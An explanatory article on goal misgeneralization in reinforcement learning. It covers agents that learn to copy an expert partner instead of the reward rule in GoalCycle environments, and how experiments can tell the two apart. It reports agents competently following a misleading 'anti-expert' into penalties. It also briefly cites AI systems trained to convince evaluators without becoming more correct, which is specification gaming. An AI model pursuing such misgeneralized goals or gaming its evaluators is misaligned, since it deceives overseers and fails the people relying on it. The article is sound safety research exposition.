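# Confounded reward sources and imitation in reinforcement learning agents

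## What the test asks and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts it to collect more reward. Sometimes two different habits earn the same reward throughout training, so the scores don't show which one the program has learned. Imitation is a well-studied example. The program encounters objects whose rewards depend on a hidden rule and can't be told from their appearance. It shares the environment with another player that already uses the rule. Working out the rule and copying the player both earn reward, so a special test is needed to find out which the program has learned to do.

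### Five spheres and a second player

Take a single run of such an environment. Five large coloured spheres stand in a field, and a player has to visit them in a certain order: red, green, blue, yellow, white, then red again. Nothing about the look or position of the spheres gives the order away, and the next run will have a new one. The first sphere a player enters always earns a point. After that each visit in the right order earns a point and each wrong visit costs one. A second player, the *expert*, knows the order and walks it from the start. These are in essence the rules of GoalCycle3D, an environment from Google DeepMind that Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) describe in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*. (The real game also pays for the same circuit walked backwards.)

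A *rule learner* is a program that uses the rewards it receives to find the correct order, and acts on that order whether or not another player is present. A *copier* goes where the other player goes, or repeats that player's earlier path, regardless of reward. When they are placed in the field one at a time with the expert, both visit red, green, blue, yellow, white, and both have ten points after ten visits. Following the expert therefore doesn't show that a program is a copier. A rule learner has good reason to follow too, since a blind guess at the order of five spheres is right only one time in twelve and wrong guesses lose points.

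Suppose instead that the second player visits the spheres in the order red, blue, white, green, yellow. Every step after the first is wrong. The copier follows anyway and has a score of minus eight after ten visits. The rule learner also starts by following, but after losing a point at the blue sphere it tries other spheres until it finds an order that earns reward. The two programs behave differently only after the first penalty, which never occurs with a correct expert. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe the rule learner's behaviour as what they would want, but when they paired DeepMind's trained agent with such a misleading player, an *anti-expert*, the agent kept following it.

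### Agent, policy, episode, memory

The *agent* is whatever chooses the actions, here a neural network that steers a figure through the field. Its *policy* is the mapping from what it has observed to the probability of each action. The *reward* is the number that comes back after each step. An *episode* is one run from a fresh start to a fixed end, 1,800 steps in GoalCycle3D's training. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected sum of rewards from the starting state $s_0$:

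$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. DeepMind's 2022 preprint, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, gives $\gamma$ as 0.99387, so a point earned a hundred steps from now counts for a little over half as much as a point earned now. The formula contains no term for following anyone.

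In *training*, the algorithm runs many episodes and updates the network after them. In *testing*, the researchers freeze the network and run it in episodes they kept out of training. They may also change part of the environment, such as who the second player is.

The agent gets only a *partial observation*, a view of some of the facts that determine what happens next. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2021), which introduced GoalCycle, represents this as a function that turns the full state of the environment into each agent's limited view. In the sphere game, walls and obstacles sometimes hide things, but the most important hidden fact is the order, which is part of the state but never visible to the agent.

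The agent needs memory because its current view doesn't contain all the information it needs to choose a sphere. When it stands between the green and blue spheres, whether it should enter blue depends on which sphere it visited last and on the rewards from its earlier visits. A policy that responds only to the current view would do the same thing every time it stood there. Both research groups therefore gave their agents a type of recurrent network called an LSTM (long short-term memory), which carries a set of numbers forward from each step to the next. DeepMind's agent also receives the previous step's reward as an input, so it can detect a penalty, though only for one step unless the memory retains it. When Bhoopchand and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with one of equal size that had no memory, the agent scored zero.

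### Two things that go by the name of learning

"Learn" refers to two different processes in this game. An agent can "learn to follow" over many hours of training, in which the algorithm changes the network's *weights*, the numerical settings that determine how it turns inputs into actions. It can also "learn the order" within seconds during a test episode, when the weights stay fixed and only the contents of its memory change.

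*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, describes an agent of this kind as a policy that chooses actions based on its weights, the current observation and a record of past events. The weights do not change during the test, so the agent can adapt only through the record. An earlier review, *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), reports the hypothesis that such a network carries out some reinforcement learning procedure of its own as it processes that record. If so, training has produced a learner, but what kind is an open question in each case.

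In the sphere game, a penalty in a test episode does not change the agent's weights as a penalty in training does. It is one more input, like the colour of a sphere, and the agent will respond to it only if training produced a policy that responds to such inputs. An agent without such a policy can therefore keep following a bad guide even as it loses points.

The line between training and test is somewhat less clear for agents built on language models. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) studies agents that keep adapting after deployment, both through their context (the text the model takes as input) and through further changes to their weights. But continued training would not remove the problem. A companion post to the Shah paper, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, points out that we can treat any moment at which a system acts as a test, and everything before it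 as training.

### Confounding

Two possible causes are *confounded* when they vary together, so that nobody can tell from the record which one caused the result. Shah and colleagues collect some examples from image recognition. One program for classifying skin lesions was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Another was trained to tell wolves from huskies, but every wolf picture in its training had snow, and it learned to answer "wolf" whenever there was snow. In the sphere game, the order that earns reward and the order the partner walks are confounded as long as the partner is an expert, because the two orders are then the same.

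More episodes of the same sort do not help. Let $B$ be the behaviour observed in an episode. The odds that the agent is a rule learner and not a copier change by the ratio

$$\frac{P(B \mid \text{rule learner})}{P(B \mid \text{copier})}$$

and if both would do the same thing behind a correct expert, the ratio is 1. A thousand flawless episodes leave the odds where they were. To move them by watching behaviour, a researcher has to create a situation in which the two would act differently, which means breaking the link between the partner's path and the reward. (Looking inside the network is another route in principle, and Shah and colleagues list it among the directions worth pursuing.)

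*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states this as a lemma. Let $U$ be the training objective and $\tilde{U}$ some other objective. The two are ambiguous over a set of training environments if, in each of those environments, exactly the same policies are optimal for both. Suppose that in some environment outside the set, every policy that is optimal for $\tilde{U}$ does very badly by $U$. An agent that is optimal for $\tilde{U}$ in every environment is then also optimal for $U in training, so a procedure that selects only for performance on $U$ may produce it, but it fails in the new environment. The proof establishes that this can happen, without giving a probability.

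Confounding in practice is a matter of degree, because real environments rarely match the definition exactly. DeepMind's scripted expert walks through the centre of each sphere, but touching the edge is enough to score, so a good rule learner could slightly outscore its expert. The training rewards therefore contain a little information that separates the two, but it may not be enough. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned points for apples and could pick up shields against monsters. They trained it on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. The agent had been rewarded for apples but never for shields, so it had evidence to separate the two goals, yet it still learned a mixture of them. How strong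 such evidence must be has to be found by experiment.

### Goal misgeneralization

The standard name for the copier's behavior is *goal misgeneralization*. Shah and colleagues set three conditions for an example. First, the system behaves well in training and badly in the test setting, with no further training in between. Second, it visibly keeps its capabilities in the test setting. Third, one can attribute a goal to it there, meaning that it scores close to the best possible on some non-trivial task. An agent that trails an anti-expert across a field full of obstacles fits the pattern because it scores terribly but still navigates competently, and "follow the partner" describes its path almost perfectly.

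The second requirement excludes ordinary breakdowns. When the same researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. The agent failed to generalize, but no goal explains its behavior. This failure is also milder, since an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1, while one that competently follows a bad guide gets a very negative score.

"Goal" here means a summary of an agent's behaviour and does not imply an inner wish or plan. Whether such summaries are useful can be tested. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to seek particular objects in small mazes, then offered them pairs of objects in combinations that training had left open. A single score per object, fitted to some of an agent's choices, predicted which object the agent would favour in about 90% of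 the held-out pairs. The agents' choices were therefore mostly consistent, although they could have been erratic.

Capability is harder to define. Shah and colleagues provisionally call a model capable of a task in some setting if tuning it to do the task well there is quick compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning might mean improving the prompt or training further on a small amount of data. Under their formal definition of goal misgeneralization, the model must have, in the test setting, the capabilities needed for the *intended* goal.

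Applied strictly, this definition makes the famous sphere example less clear-cut. To achieve the intended goal without a reliable guide, the agent must be able to move around the field and work out an order from rewards and penalties. It can clearly move around the field. As for working out an order, Shah and colleagues argue that the agent observes its rewards and so could in principle notice that it is going wrong. But the capabilities they list for this example are traversing the environment and imitating another agent, and Bhoopchand and colleagues found that the agent could not solve the task when the expert was absent for a whole episode. Researchers could settle the question under this definition by training the agent briefly without an expert and checking whether it learns to find an order much faster than a fresh network does.

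Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave an earlier, weaker definition in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They count a case if the test reward is low and the agent's path is more probable if it is pursuing some reward than if it is running a fixed, unoptimized routine. In their best-known example, they trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end. The sphere agent would meet this definition without any argument about what it could be tuned to do.

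### Why a wrong reward is a different problem

If the designers had rewarded the agent for staying close to the expert, an agent that copied the expert would be doing exactly what they rewarded, and the fault would lie in the reward. This would be *specification gaming*, or goal misspecification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. In the sphere game, the reward is sound because it is positive for correct visits and negative for wrong ones, in both training and testing.

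One can tell the two apart by asking what the reward would have been if the system had done the intended thing. For the spheres, a line of code gives the answer. The answer can be much less clear in other cases. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chat model, gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* leaves open which kind of failure that was, because it is unclear whether the people who rated the model's answers in training would have preferred a refusal.

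The contrast holds for the reward function but not for everything the designers chose. DeepMind's training also included a separate term that trained the network to predict where its partner was, and the only partners it supplied were near-perfect experts. Google DeepMind (2020) has used "task specification" broadly to include the training environment and auxiliary rewards as well as the main reward. By that usage, a training set with no bad guides is also a specification flaw. The experiments don't depend on this label, but it suggests looking for a repair in the mix of partners, since the reward needs no correction.

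### The order of work

A test of this kind has five steps, and each depends on the one before. First, the researcher builds objects whose rewards the agent cannot see, because an agent that can see them doesn't need a partner. Second, the researcher adds a partner and whatever else the agent needs to learn from it, since agents don't do so by default. Third, the researcher removes the partner for all or part of an episode to measure how far the agent's score depends on it. Fourth, the researcher breaks the correlation between following the partner and earning rewards, and lets the partner lead the agent into penalties. If the agent still follows, the fifth step is to retrain it with partners of mixed quality and repeat the tests with partners it has not met.

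## Building objects whose rewards cannot be seen

The designer of such a test must choose the number of goal objects, the rule that determines which one gives a reward, the penalty for a wrong visit, how much of the field the agent sees, and whether it sees its own reward. GoalCycle and GoalCycle3D differ on nearly all of these. In both, simple arithmetic on the rewards explains much of what the agents learned.

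### Choosing what to hide

GoalCycle's developer first tried hiding the location of the reward, using a cluttered grid in which agents had to find a single goal tile among obstacles. According to a blog post on the project, *Social learning in goal navigation tasks* (2020), beginners in that grid learned no better beside two experts than alone. They could find the tile by themselves, and they were seldom close enough to an expert to watch it. An earlier post, *Goal cycle environments*, says that skill in a maze is mostly efficient searching and that a beginner doesn't gain much from watching someone else search.

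GoalCycle hides the order of the goals, but players can discover where the goals are. All players keep returning to the same few tiles, so beginners and experts meet often. Beginners can also learn the order easily by watching an expert, because a few of the expert's moves reveal it.

An agent can learn from a partner only if something relevant to the reward is hidden from the agent. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* includes a short proof for a simplified case, in which the agent sees everything that determines its reward and learns a separate value for each possible state. If the expert's behaviour doesn't affect the reward, the state already determines what the agent's actions will earn, so the expert's movements add no information.

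A designer can also hide too much. In another experiment from the 2020 post, the developer hid the goal tiles from the beginner but left them visible to two experts. The beginner learned to follow the experts very reliably but never reached their level. This setup is good for training an agent to copy, but it can't show whether an agent prefers copying to working out the rule, because an agent that can't see the tiles has little to guide it except the experts' behavior.

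### The rules of GoalCycle

The standard grid in *Goal cycle environments* measures 13 by 13 squares. At the start of each episode, the program places 3 goal tiles and 11 pieces of clutter at random. Walls and clutter block movement and sight, but players can walk over and see through goal tiles and one another. The goal tiles are numbered 0, 1 and 2 but look identical.

An agent earns one point for the first tile it steps on, whichever it is. After that, it earns a point each time it goes from tile $x$ to tile $x+1$, with tile 0 following tile 2. It receives a penalty $p$ for stepping on a tile out of order. The designer can adjust $p$, which Ndousse and colleagues set at 1.5 in their main experiments.

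With $n$ tiles there are $(n-1)!$ different circuits, because a player can join a circuit at any point. That makes two circuits for three tiles and six for four. The hidden rule in the three-tile game is therefore just which of two directions to go round.

The agent sees a window of 7 by 7 squares, less than a third of the grid, as a picture of 27 by 27 pixels. It can turn left, turn right or step forward. The software's four other actions do nothing useful here. The small window makes the tiles harder to find, but a larger one would not reveal their order. EnvPool's *MarlGrid*, a current reimplementation of the software, can give the agent the whole grid, but even that format records only the type of object on each square, not the tile's number.

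### What a wrong guess costs

After its first tile, an agent with no information has two tiles to choose from and is wrong half the time. If it keeps choosing at random, its average reward per move is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1+\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot(-p)=\frac{1-p}{2}$$

A player that moves at random gains a quarter of a point per move on average when the penalty $p$ is 0.5, and loses a quarter of a point when $p$ is 1.5. Once $p$ exceeds 1, such a player would do better to stop after the first tile.

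An agent that remembers its mistakes is in a much better position. There are only two circuits, so a single error identifies the right one. It makes that error in half of all episodes and pays $p$ for it, which comes to $p/2$ per episode on average, however long the episode lasts. It also misses the point that a correct move would have earned. Over $k$ moves after the first tile, its expected score is

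$$1+k-\frac{1+p}{2}$$

*Goal cycle environments* describes an episode in which a trained agent stepped on 16 correct tiles in a row. The table gives expected scores for four kinds of player over 16 visits, so $k$ is 15.

| Player | $p=0$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=1$ | $p=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 8.5 | 4.75 | 1 | −2.75 |
| Stops after the first tile | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remembers its error | 15.5 | 15.25 | 15 | 14.75 |
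| Knows the order in advance | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The bottom two rows never differ by more than 1.25 points, so an agent that can already learn from an error gains very little from an expert, even at the highest penalty shown. It is also never sensible for such an agent to give up at these penalties, because over 15 moves, stopping after the first tile would score higher only if the penalty were above 29.

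A penalty of 1.5 makes the game hard to learn. A new network moves more or less at random, and at this penalty its visits to the tiles lose points on average. Training makes those visits rarer, so the agent learns to stay off the tiles before it has developed the memory that would make them profitable. When Ndousse and colleagues trained agents alone at this penalty, every run ended with an agent that stepped on one tile and then stopped. *Goal cycle environments* calls the reward signal "deceptive" when the penalty is large.

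With no penalty, random movement already earns half a point per move, so training draws the agent towards the tiles from the start, and memory roughly doubles its score. Ndousse and colleagues trained agents beside experts with $p$ set to 0, and the agents didn't come to rely on the experts. When moved to a four-tile grid, these agents scored about as well as the three-tile experts did there, which suggests that they had learned to solve the three-tile game by themselves. The experiment compared only penalties of 0 and 1.5, so it doesn't show where between the two a partner becomes useful, though the arithmetic suggests somewhere around 1.

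Raising the penalty also has a limit, because a beginner can learn to avoid the tiles even when experts are present. The 2020 post reports this for three tiles and conjectures that four or more would help, since more of the half-right strategies would still involve visiting tiles. The arithmetic supports the conjecture. With three tiles, the best an agent can do with an incomplete circuit is to go back and forth between two of them. One of those moves is right and the other wrong, so it earns $(1-p)/2$ per move, the same as random movement. With four tiles it can repeat 0, 1, 2, 0, which contains two right moves and one wrong one, and earn

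$$\frac{2-p}{3}$$

per move. This is positive for any penalty below 2, whereas random movement among four tiles earns $(1-2p)/3$ and starts to lose points once $p$ passes 0.5. Between those two values, an agent that knows part of the order has a reason to keep visiting tiles and can improve from there. The drawback is that a four-tile expert is harder to train. Even for three tiles, Ndousse and colleagues had to raise the penalty in stages to get good experts.

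### Whether the agent sees its own reward

The training algorithm uses every reward, but the network receives only the inputs the designer gives it. Suppose those inputs are a picture of the grid, and nothing in the picture changes when the agent loses 1.5 points. The agent then can't learn from a mistake during an episode, however good its memory is. Following a partner is its only reliable way to score well, so the researcher would learn nothing by observing that it follows.

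GoalCycle offers two solutions. The designer can feed the reward to the network as a number, or turn on success colouring, which Ndousse and colleagues call a prestige cue, after the tendency of people and animals to learn from those who seem successful. Each player's colour shifts from red towards blue as it earns rewards. The software keeps a running total $c_t$ for each player:

$$c_t=\begin{cases}\alpha\,c_{t-1}+r_t & \text{if } r_t\ge 0\\ 0 & \text{if } r_t<0\end{cases}$$

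Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\alpha$ is a decay factor of 0.99, so a point loses half its weight in about 69 steps. A penalty wipes out the total immediately. The share of blue in the player's colour is $1/(1+e^{-c_t})$, and the rest is red. Players see their own colour and everyone else's, so an agent can detect its own penalties from the picture alone. The agent that visited 16 tiles without a mistake had learned from pictures, without receiving a numerical reward.

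Anyone who rebuilds the environment should check the colour settings. As printed, the formula gives an even mix of red and blue when the total is zero, although Ndousse and colleagues describe a player that has just been penalised as red. EnvPool has a separate setting for how strongly the total affects the colour. Its default decay factor is 0.95, which halves the weight of a point in about 14 steps.

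Success colouring also complicates the test because it shows the agent whether its partner's path is currently earning points, which is another cue correlated with reward in training. The 2020 post warns that a high-scoring agent may simply be following a policy such as "follow a blue agent". Such an agent would abandon a partner that ran into penalties, because the partner would turn red. An observer who ignored the colours would think the agent had learned the rule, yet it might be unable to act sensibly when no blue player was around. A reward number doesn't have this problem, since it concerns only the agent's own visits. EnvPool leaves the colouring off by default, which is the safer choice for a test of copying. A researcher who needs the colouring could add episodes in which the partner's colour stays fixed whatever the partner earns.

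### The rules of GoalCycle3D

DeepMind kept the hidden circuit but changed much of the rest. The field is a square with sides of 16 to 37 metres. It has bumpy ground, obstacles to walk around, and others to jump over or crouch under. Each goal sphere's diameter is two metres plus an eighth of the field's side, so a 32-metre field has spheres six metres across.

As in the opening example, correct visits give a reward of +1 and wrong ones give −1. After an error, the player continues as though the wrong sphere had been its first. Since a circuit has no fixed beginning, the player can join it from wherever it is, and one mistake doesn't spoil the rest of the episode. Returning to the sphere it has just left gives a reward of 0.

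Because the reversed circuit pays too, the expert has two equally good routes, and researchers can later check which one the agent has picked up. The second route also doubles the chance of guessing correctly. The probability that a player picks a rewarded order at random is

$$\frac{2}{(n-1)!}$$

With three spheres this equals 1, because every possible circuit is correct in one direction or the other, which leaves nothing to discover. DeepMind always used at least four spheres.

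| Spheres | Chance of guessing a whole order | Average reward of a blind second visit | Average reward of a blind third visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/3 | +1/3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/12 | 0 | −1/3 |
| 6 | 1/60 | −1/5 | −1/2 |

The third-visit column assumes that the second visit was right and that the player doesn't turn back. The penalty is 1 in every row, so the number of spheres determines how well blind exploration scores, as the size of the penalty does in GoalCycle. With four spheres, blind exploration at least breaks even on the second and third visits, but with six it loses points on both.

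The game is easier for an agent that learns as it goes than the chance of guessing a whole order suggests. Four spheres allow three circuits if direction is ignored. If the second visit is wrong, the first two spheres aren't neighbours and only one circuit fits. If it is right, two circuits remain, and the third visit shows which is correct. A player that remembers what happened therefore never needs more than one penalty and averages two thirds of a penalty per episode. For comparison, DeepMind's scripted bot scored about 20 points in a representative four-sphere game on a 32-metre field.

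The difficulty is again in training. When Bhoopchand and colleagues trained an agent alone on five spheres, it learned to avoid all of them and scored zero, even though the first visit always earns a reward. This is probably because, as the table shows, a blind second visit earns nothing on average and a blind third visit loses points, so an untrained network gains little by continuing.

An agent that knows only part of the circuit still earns some reward, as in GoalCycle with four tiles. DeepMind tested this by having its bot repeat only part of a five-sphere circuit. The bot averaged 1.2 points with two spheres, 8.3 with three, 12.6 with four and 23.5 with the full circuit. An agent that can follow the bot for part of the way therefore already gets some reward to learn from.

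### What the agent senses, and what the colours are for

The GoalCycle3D agent senses its surroundings with a simulated LIDAR rather than images. The LIDAR sends out a 14 by 14 grid of rays in all directions. Each ray returns the type and distance of the first object it hits and, if the object is a sphere, its colour. The agent can't sense anything behind that object. The network also receives the previous step's reward.

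The spheres in a game all have different colours, unlike GoalCycle's identical tiles. The program draws the colours at random from a set of eight and draws the order separately, so the colours don't reveal the order. Within a game, though, an agent that has found that green follows red can recognise the green sphere from anywhere with a clear view, while a GoalCycle agent has to tell its tiles apart by position.

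This gives the 3D agent two ways to remember a circuit: as a sequence of colours or as a path across the ground. Bhoopchand and colleagues didn't determine which one their agent used. They suggest moving the spheres at the moment the expert disappears while keeping the order the same. An agent that had memorised a path would then go to the wrong places. (Objects whose appearance does predict their reward call for a different test, which comes later.)

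The positions of the spheres may reveal slightly more about the correct route than the colours do. Routes differ in how often they cross themselves, and DeepMind adjusted its random sampling so that each number of crossings came up equally often in training. When five spheres sit at the corners of a regular pentagon, only one of the twelve possible circuits, the ring around the outside, has no crossings. If routes without crossings are as common as every other type, that ring will be correct more often than one time in twelve. An agent could then learn a mild preference for it without help from a partner or from its rewards. Drawing the order uniformly for each layout, without balancing the crossings, would keep the positions from carrying any information.

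### Layouts that an agent can memorise

If the goal objects kept the same positions and order in every episode, the agent could memorise the route in its weights during training. It would then score well without using its partner or finding the rule from its rewards, and in a solo trial on the familiar layout it would look like a perfect rule learner. Bhoopchand and colleagues give this as a reason for training on varied tasks, since an agent that has memorised a route ignores an expert and fails when the layout changes.

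Both environments therefore place their goals at random, and a test should use layouts that training did not. DeepMind estimated the chance of an accidental repeat by dividing a 32-metre field into 25 large blocks. Five spheres can occupy these blocks in 53,130 ways, and the choice of colours brings the total to about three million combinations. For flat, empty fields of that size, training used at most 50 combinations and testing used 12, so the chance that any test layout had already appeared in training was around one in 5,000. A finer division would make that chance smaller.

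The order also has to stay the same for the whole episode, or what the agent learned from an early penalty would soon be out of date. Bhoopchand and colleagues list this among the unstated assumptions of their method, along with goals that are all visible, a first reward that is easy to find and mistakes the agent can recover from. Being able to recover from mistakes matters a great deal for telling a copier from a rule learner. If the first wrong visit ended the episode, a rule learner could not use what it had found out, and both kinds of agent would do best to follow the partner.

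### A simpler design with two kinds of object

An environment doesn't need to use sequences. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) puts two players on a 5-by-5 grid with ten objects of two kinds. In each episode, one kind is the target. A player removes an object by entering its square, and both players receive +1 if the object was of the target kind and −1 if it wasn't. Only one player, the principal, receives the target kind as an input. The other, the assistant, has to infer it within the ten-step episode.

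The assistant raised the score modestly when moving carried no penalty. The pair averaged 4.6 points, compared with 4.0 for a principal trained to play alone and 4.9 for a pair in which both players could see the target. When the principal lost 0.4 points per move, the pair scored 3.6 and the lone principal 1.2, and the assistant's pickups accounted for 3.2 of the pair's points. The principal hardly needed to move in this version, because the assistant could also learn from seeing it stay still. A companion paper, *Training an Interactive Helper* (2019), describes the same behaviour. If the first object to appear was a bad one, the informed player stayed still, and the helper then collected the other kind.

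An assistant that only followed its partner would get nothing from a partner that stands still, and would find an empty square wherever the partner had already picked something up. To benefit, it has to work out which kind of object the partner prefers and then find others like it. The design therefore separates copying a route from copying a choice more cleanly than the circuit games do.

As it stands, however, the design doesn't confound two sources of information. Woodward and colleagues withheld the rewards until the end of each episode, so the assistant couldn't find the target kind by trying an object and could learn it only from the principal. To test copying against rule learning, a designer would have to give the assistant each reward as it occurs. A single pickup would then reveal the target kind, since there are only two. A blind first pickup would be wrong half the time, and each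 mistake would lose a point and waste some steps, so the principal's knowledge would be worth roughly half a point to one point per episode. That is a little less than in the three-tile GoalCycle at a penalty of 1.5, and a designer could raise it in the same way, with a larger penalty.

Woodward and colleagues also paired their trained assistants with ten human players, in a version where the objects were lemons and plums. The players scored 4.2 on average with an assistant and 3.8 without one. In 12% of the episodes, the assistant misread its partner and collected only the wrong fruit. It lost a point for each one but could not detect the loss because the rewards were withheld.

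## Adding a partner and getting the agent to learn from it

An environment with hidden rewards can test copying only if the agent has learned something from a partner in training, and often it hasn't. Several groups have trained agents for millions of steps beside a competent partner and found that the agents did no better than they would have alone. Whether an agent learns from its partner depends on both the partner and the training method.

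### Scripted and trained experts

The simplest partner is a hand-written program that is given the answer. The bot in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* receives the rewarded order as input, navigates with the game engine's route planner, and jumps or crouches when it bumps into an obstacle. *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (Borsa, Munos and colleagues, 2017) gave its agents a scripted "teacher" that always knew where the goal was.

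A partner like this never makes a wrong visit, so the agent has no reason during training to check whether the partner is right. A scripted partner also moves in a recognisable way, and the agent could learn to respond to that. The DeepMind team therefore recorded one of its members, who knew the order, playing the game and replayed the recordings as partners in held-out tests. The human took a few seconds to start and varied the path between circuits, but the agent could follow these recordings too. The team switched off collisions for the replayed partner so that the agent couldn't push it off course.

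Ndousse and colleagues used trained experts, which have no privileged information. They are agents of the same kind as the beginner that have already learned to find the order by trial and error. A new agent learns nothing useful at a penalty of 1.5, so the experts' training has to start at a lower penalty. In one run shown in the paper, the future expert played 81,920 episodes at a penalty of 0.5 before the penalty rose to 1.

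A trained expert has to work out the order again in every episode. With three tiles, even a perfect expert makes a wrong move in half of all episodes. A beginner that copies every move loses reward by copying that mistake, while a beginner that waits until the expert has finished exploring avoids this loss. This makes the confounding slightly weaker than with a scripted expert, but only at the start of an episode. After that, the expert's path is the same as the rewarded path again, and in this version of the game the expert's colour also shows that it is earning points.

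Trained experts bring some complications. They can see the beginner and may react to it. In *Social learning in goal navigation tasks*, the two experts had trained together, so one could in principle have been following the other. A researcher can rule this out by checking that each expert can find the order on its own. Experts may also do badly outside the task they trained on. The three-tile experts of Ndousse and colleagues got large negative scores when they had to play with four tiles. Finally, Borsa and colleagues point out that a partner with a fixed policy is part of the learner's environment, but if the partner is still training, that environment keeps changing. Freezing the expert's weights avoids this.

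The script has a practical advantage for the later tests because the same program, given a wrong order, becomes an anti-expert that moves in exactly the same way as the expert.

### What the partner has to know

The short proof in DeepMind's preprint, mentioned earlier, says that reinforcement learning can't produce copying in a fully observed *tabular* setting. "Tabular" means that the agent keeps a separate number for every combination of state and action. The argument is easy to write out. Let $x$ stand for everything in the environment that bears on the agent's reward, and $y$ for the partner's position. The partner affects neither $x$ nor the reward $r$. The long-run value $Q$ of taking action $a$ then satisfies

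$$Q(x,y,a)=r(x,a)+\gamma\sum_{x'}P(x'\mid x,a)\sum_{y'}P(y'\mid y)\,\max_{a'}Q(x',y',a')$$

where $x'$ and $y'$ are the next values of $x$ and $y$. Start with a table of zeros and apply the equation over and over, which is a standard way of finding $Q$. After the first pass every entry is $r(x,a)$, and $y$ doesn't appear. If $y$ is absent after one pass, it is absent after the next, because the probabilities $P(y'\mid y)$ simply add up to 1. The finished table therefore has the same values wherever the partner stands, and an agent that acts on it has no reason to look at the partner.

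GoalCycle3D breaks two of the assumptions. First, the order is hidden, so the agent can't see all of $x$ and has reason to watch the partner, whose movements are evidence about the missing part. Second, the agent uses a neural network instead of a table. A network produces similar outputs for similar states, so the habit of watching the partner that the agent learns in one layout can carry over to layouts it has never seen.

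Borsa and colleagues came close to testing the first point. Their grid had two rooms, and in each episode the goal was in one of the eight corners. The agent received separate maps of the walls, its own position, the teacher and the goal, and the researchers could leave out the teacher map or the goal map. When the agent could see the goal, the teacher didn't affect how fast it learned or how well it finally performed. When it couldn't, agents with and without a teacher did equally well early in training, but those with a teacher later did better. The researchers then added a third and a fourth room. In the largest layout, agents that had no teacher and couldn't see the goal sometimes failed to reach it, while an agent with a teacher could do the task almost from the start of its training there.

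They then limited the agent's view to a window about the size of one room, so it had to stay near the teacher to benefit from it. The teacher didn't help in a single room, but it did in the larger layouts, even when the goal showed up in the agent's window. Agents with a teacher matched or slightly beat lone agents that could see the goal when it was inside their window, presumably because the teacher's route let them skip rooms that a lone agent would have had to search.

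Such an agent could repeat the teacher's moves, or it could work out from them which goal was active and then go there by itself. Borsa and colleagues saw the first behaviour, with their agent looking for the teacher, getting as close to it as possible and following it to the goal. This worked without further training in a layout of nine rooms. When they took the teacher away, the agent went to a goal only if it could already see one, and otherwise waited in the room where it had started. It had crossed these rooms many times without learning to search them. To fix this, the researchers hid the teacher with a probability that rose every 250,000 steps, from 25% to 50%, 75% and finally 100%. By the end, the agent could find the goals alone.

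Ndousse and colleagues contrast their work with this result, since their experts have no privileged information and beginners still learn from them. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the expert still gains information that the beginner lacks, as the tabular argument requires. Nobody knows the order at the start of a GoalCycle episode, but an expert that has learned it by visiting two or three tiles knows something the beginner doesn't.

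### How a demonstration can fail to teach anything

Hidden information makes a partner useful, but the agent may still never discover this. Ndousse and colleagues explain why with an example. An agent has to pick up a key, use it to open a door and walk through to a goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward, and every other step earns 0. An expert in the same room opens the door, which a beginner moving at random would hardly ever do. Ideally, the beginner would learn something from seeing this.

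Many training algorithms adjust the network's weights $\theta$ along a *policy gradient*, a direction in which the expected reward goes up. For one episode of $T$ steps, the estimate $g$ of this direction is

$$g=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}R_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),\qquad R_t=r_{t+1}+\gamma\,r_{t+2}+\gamma^2 r_{t+3}+\dots$$

Each term makes the action $a_t$ that the agent chose in state $s_t$ more likely, in proportion to the reward $R_t$ that came afterwards. Suppose the expert opens the door at step 40 and the beginner never reaches the goal. Every reward in the episode is 0, so every $R_t$ is 0. The open door appears in the sum as part of $s_{40}$, but its term is multiplied by 0 like all the others. The gradient is therefore 0, the weights don't change, and the agent learns nothing from this episode's demonstration.

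Q-learning, which estimates the values $Q$ directly, avoids this only briefly. A new network's estimates are small random numbers. Training pulls the estimate for each state towards the estimate for the state that followed it, so at first the network links states that occur in sequence. But as the zero rewards continue, all the estimates shrink to 0. When the beginner then first sees the open door, the training target for that state is also 0, which the network can output without representing the door.

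GoalCycle isn't quite like this, because the first tile always gives a reward. But $R_t$ counts only the rewards still to come. If an agent steps on one tile and then avoids the rest, $R_t$ is 0 at every later step, while the experts are walking their circuit. The algorithm that Ndousse and colleagues used, PPO (proximal policy optimization), compares the reward with the network's forecast of it. Once the forecast for the rest of the episode also settles at 0, the agent has nothing left to learn from.

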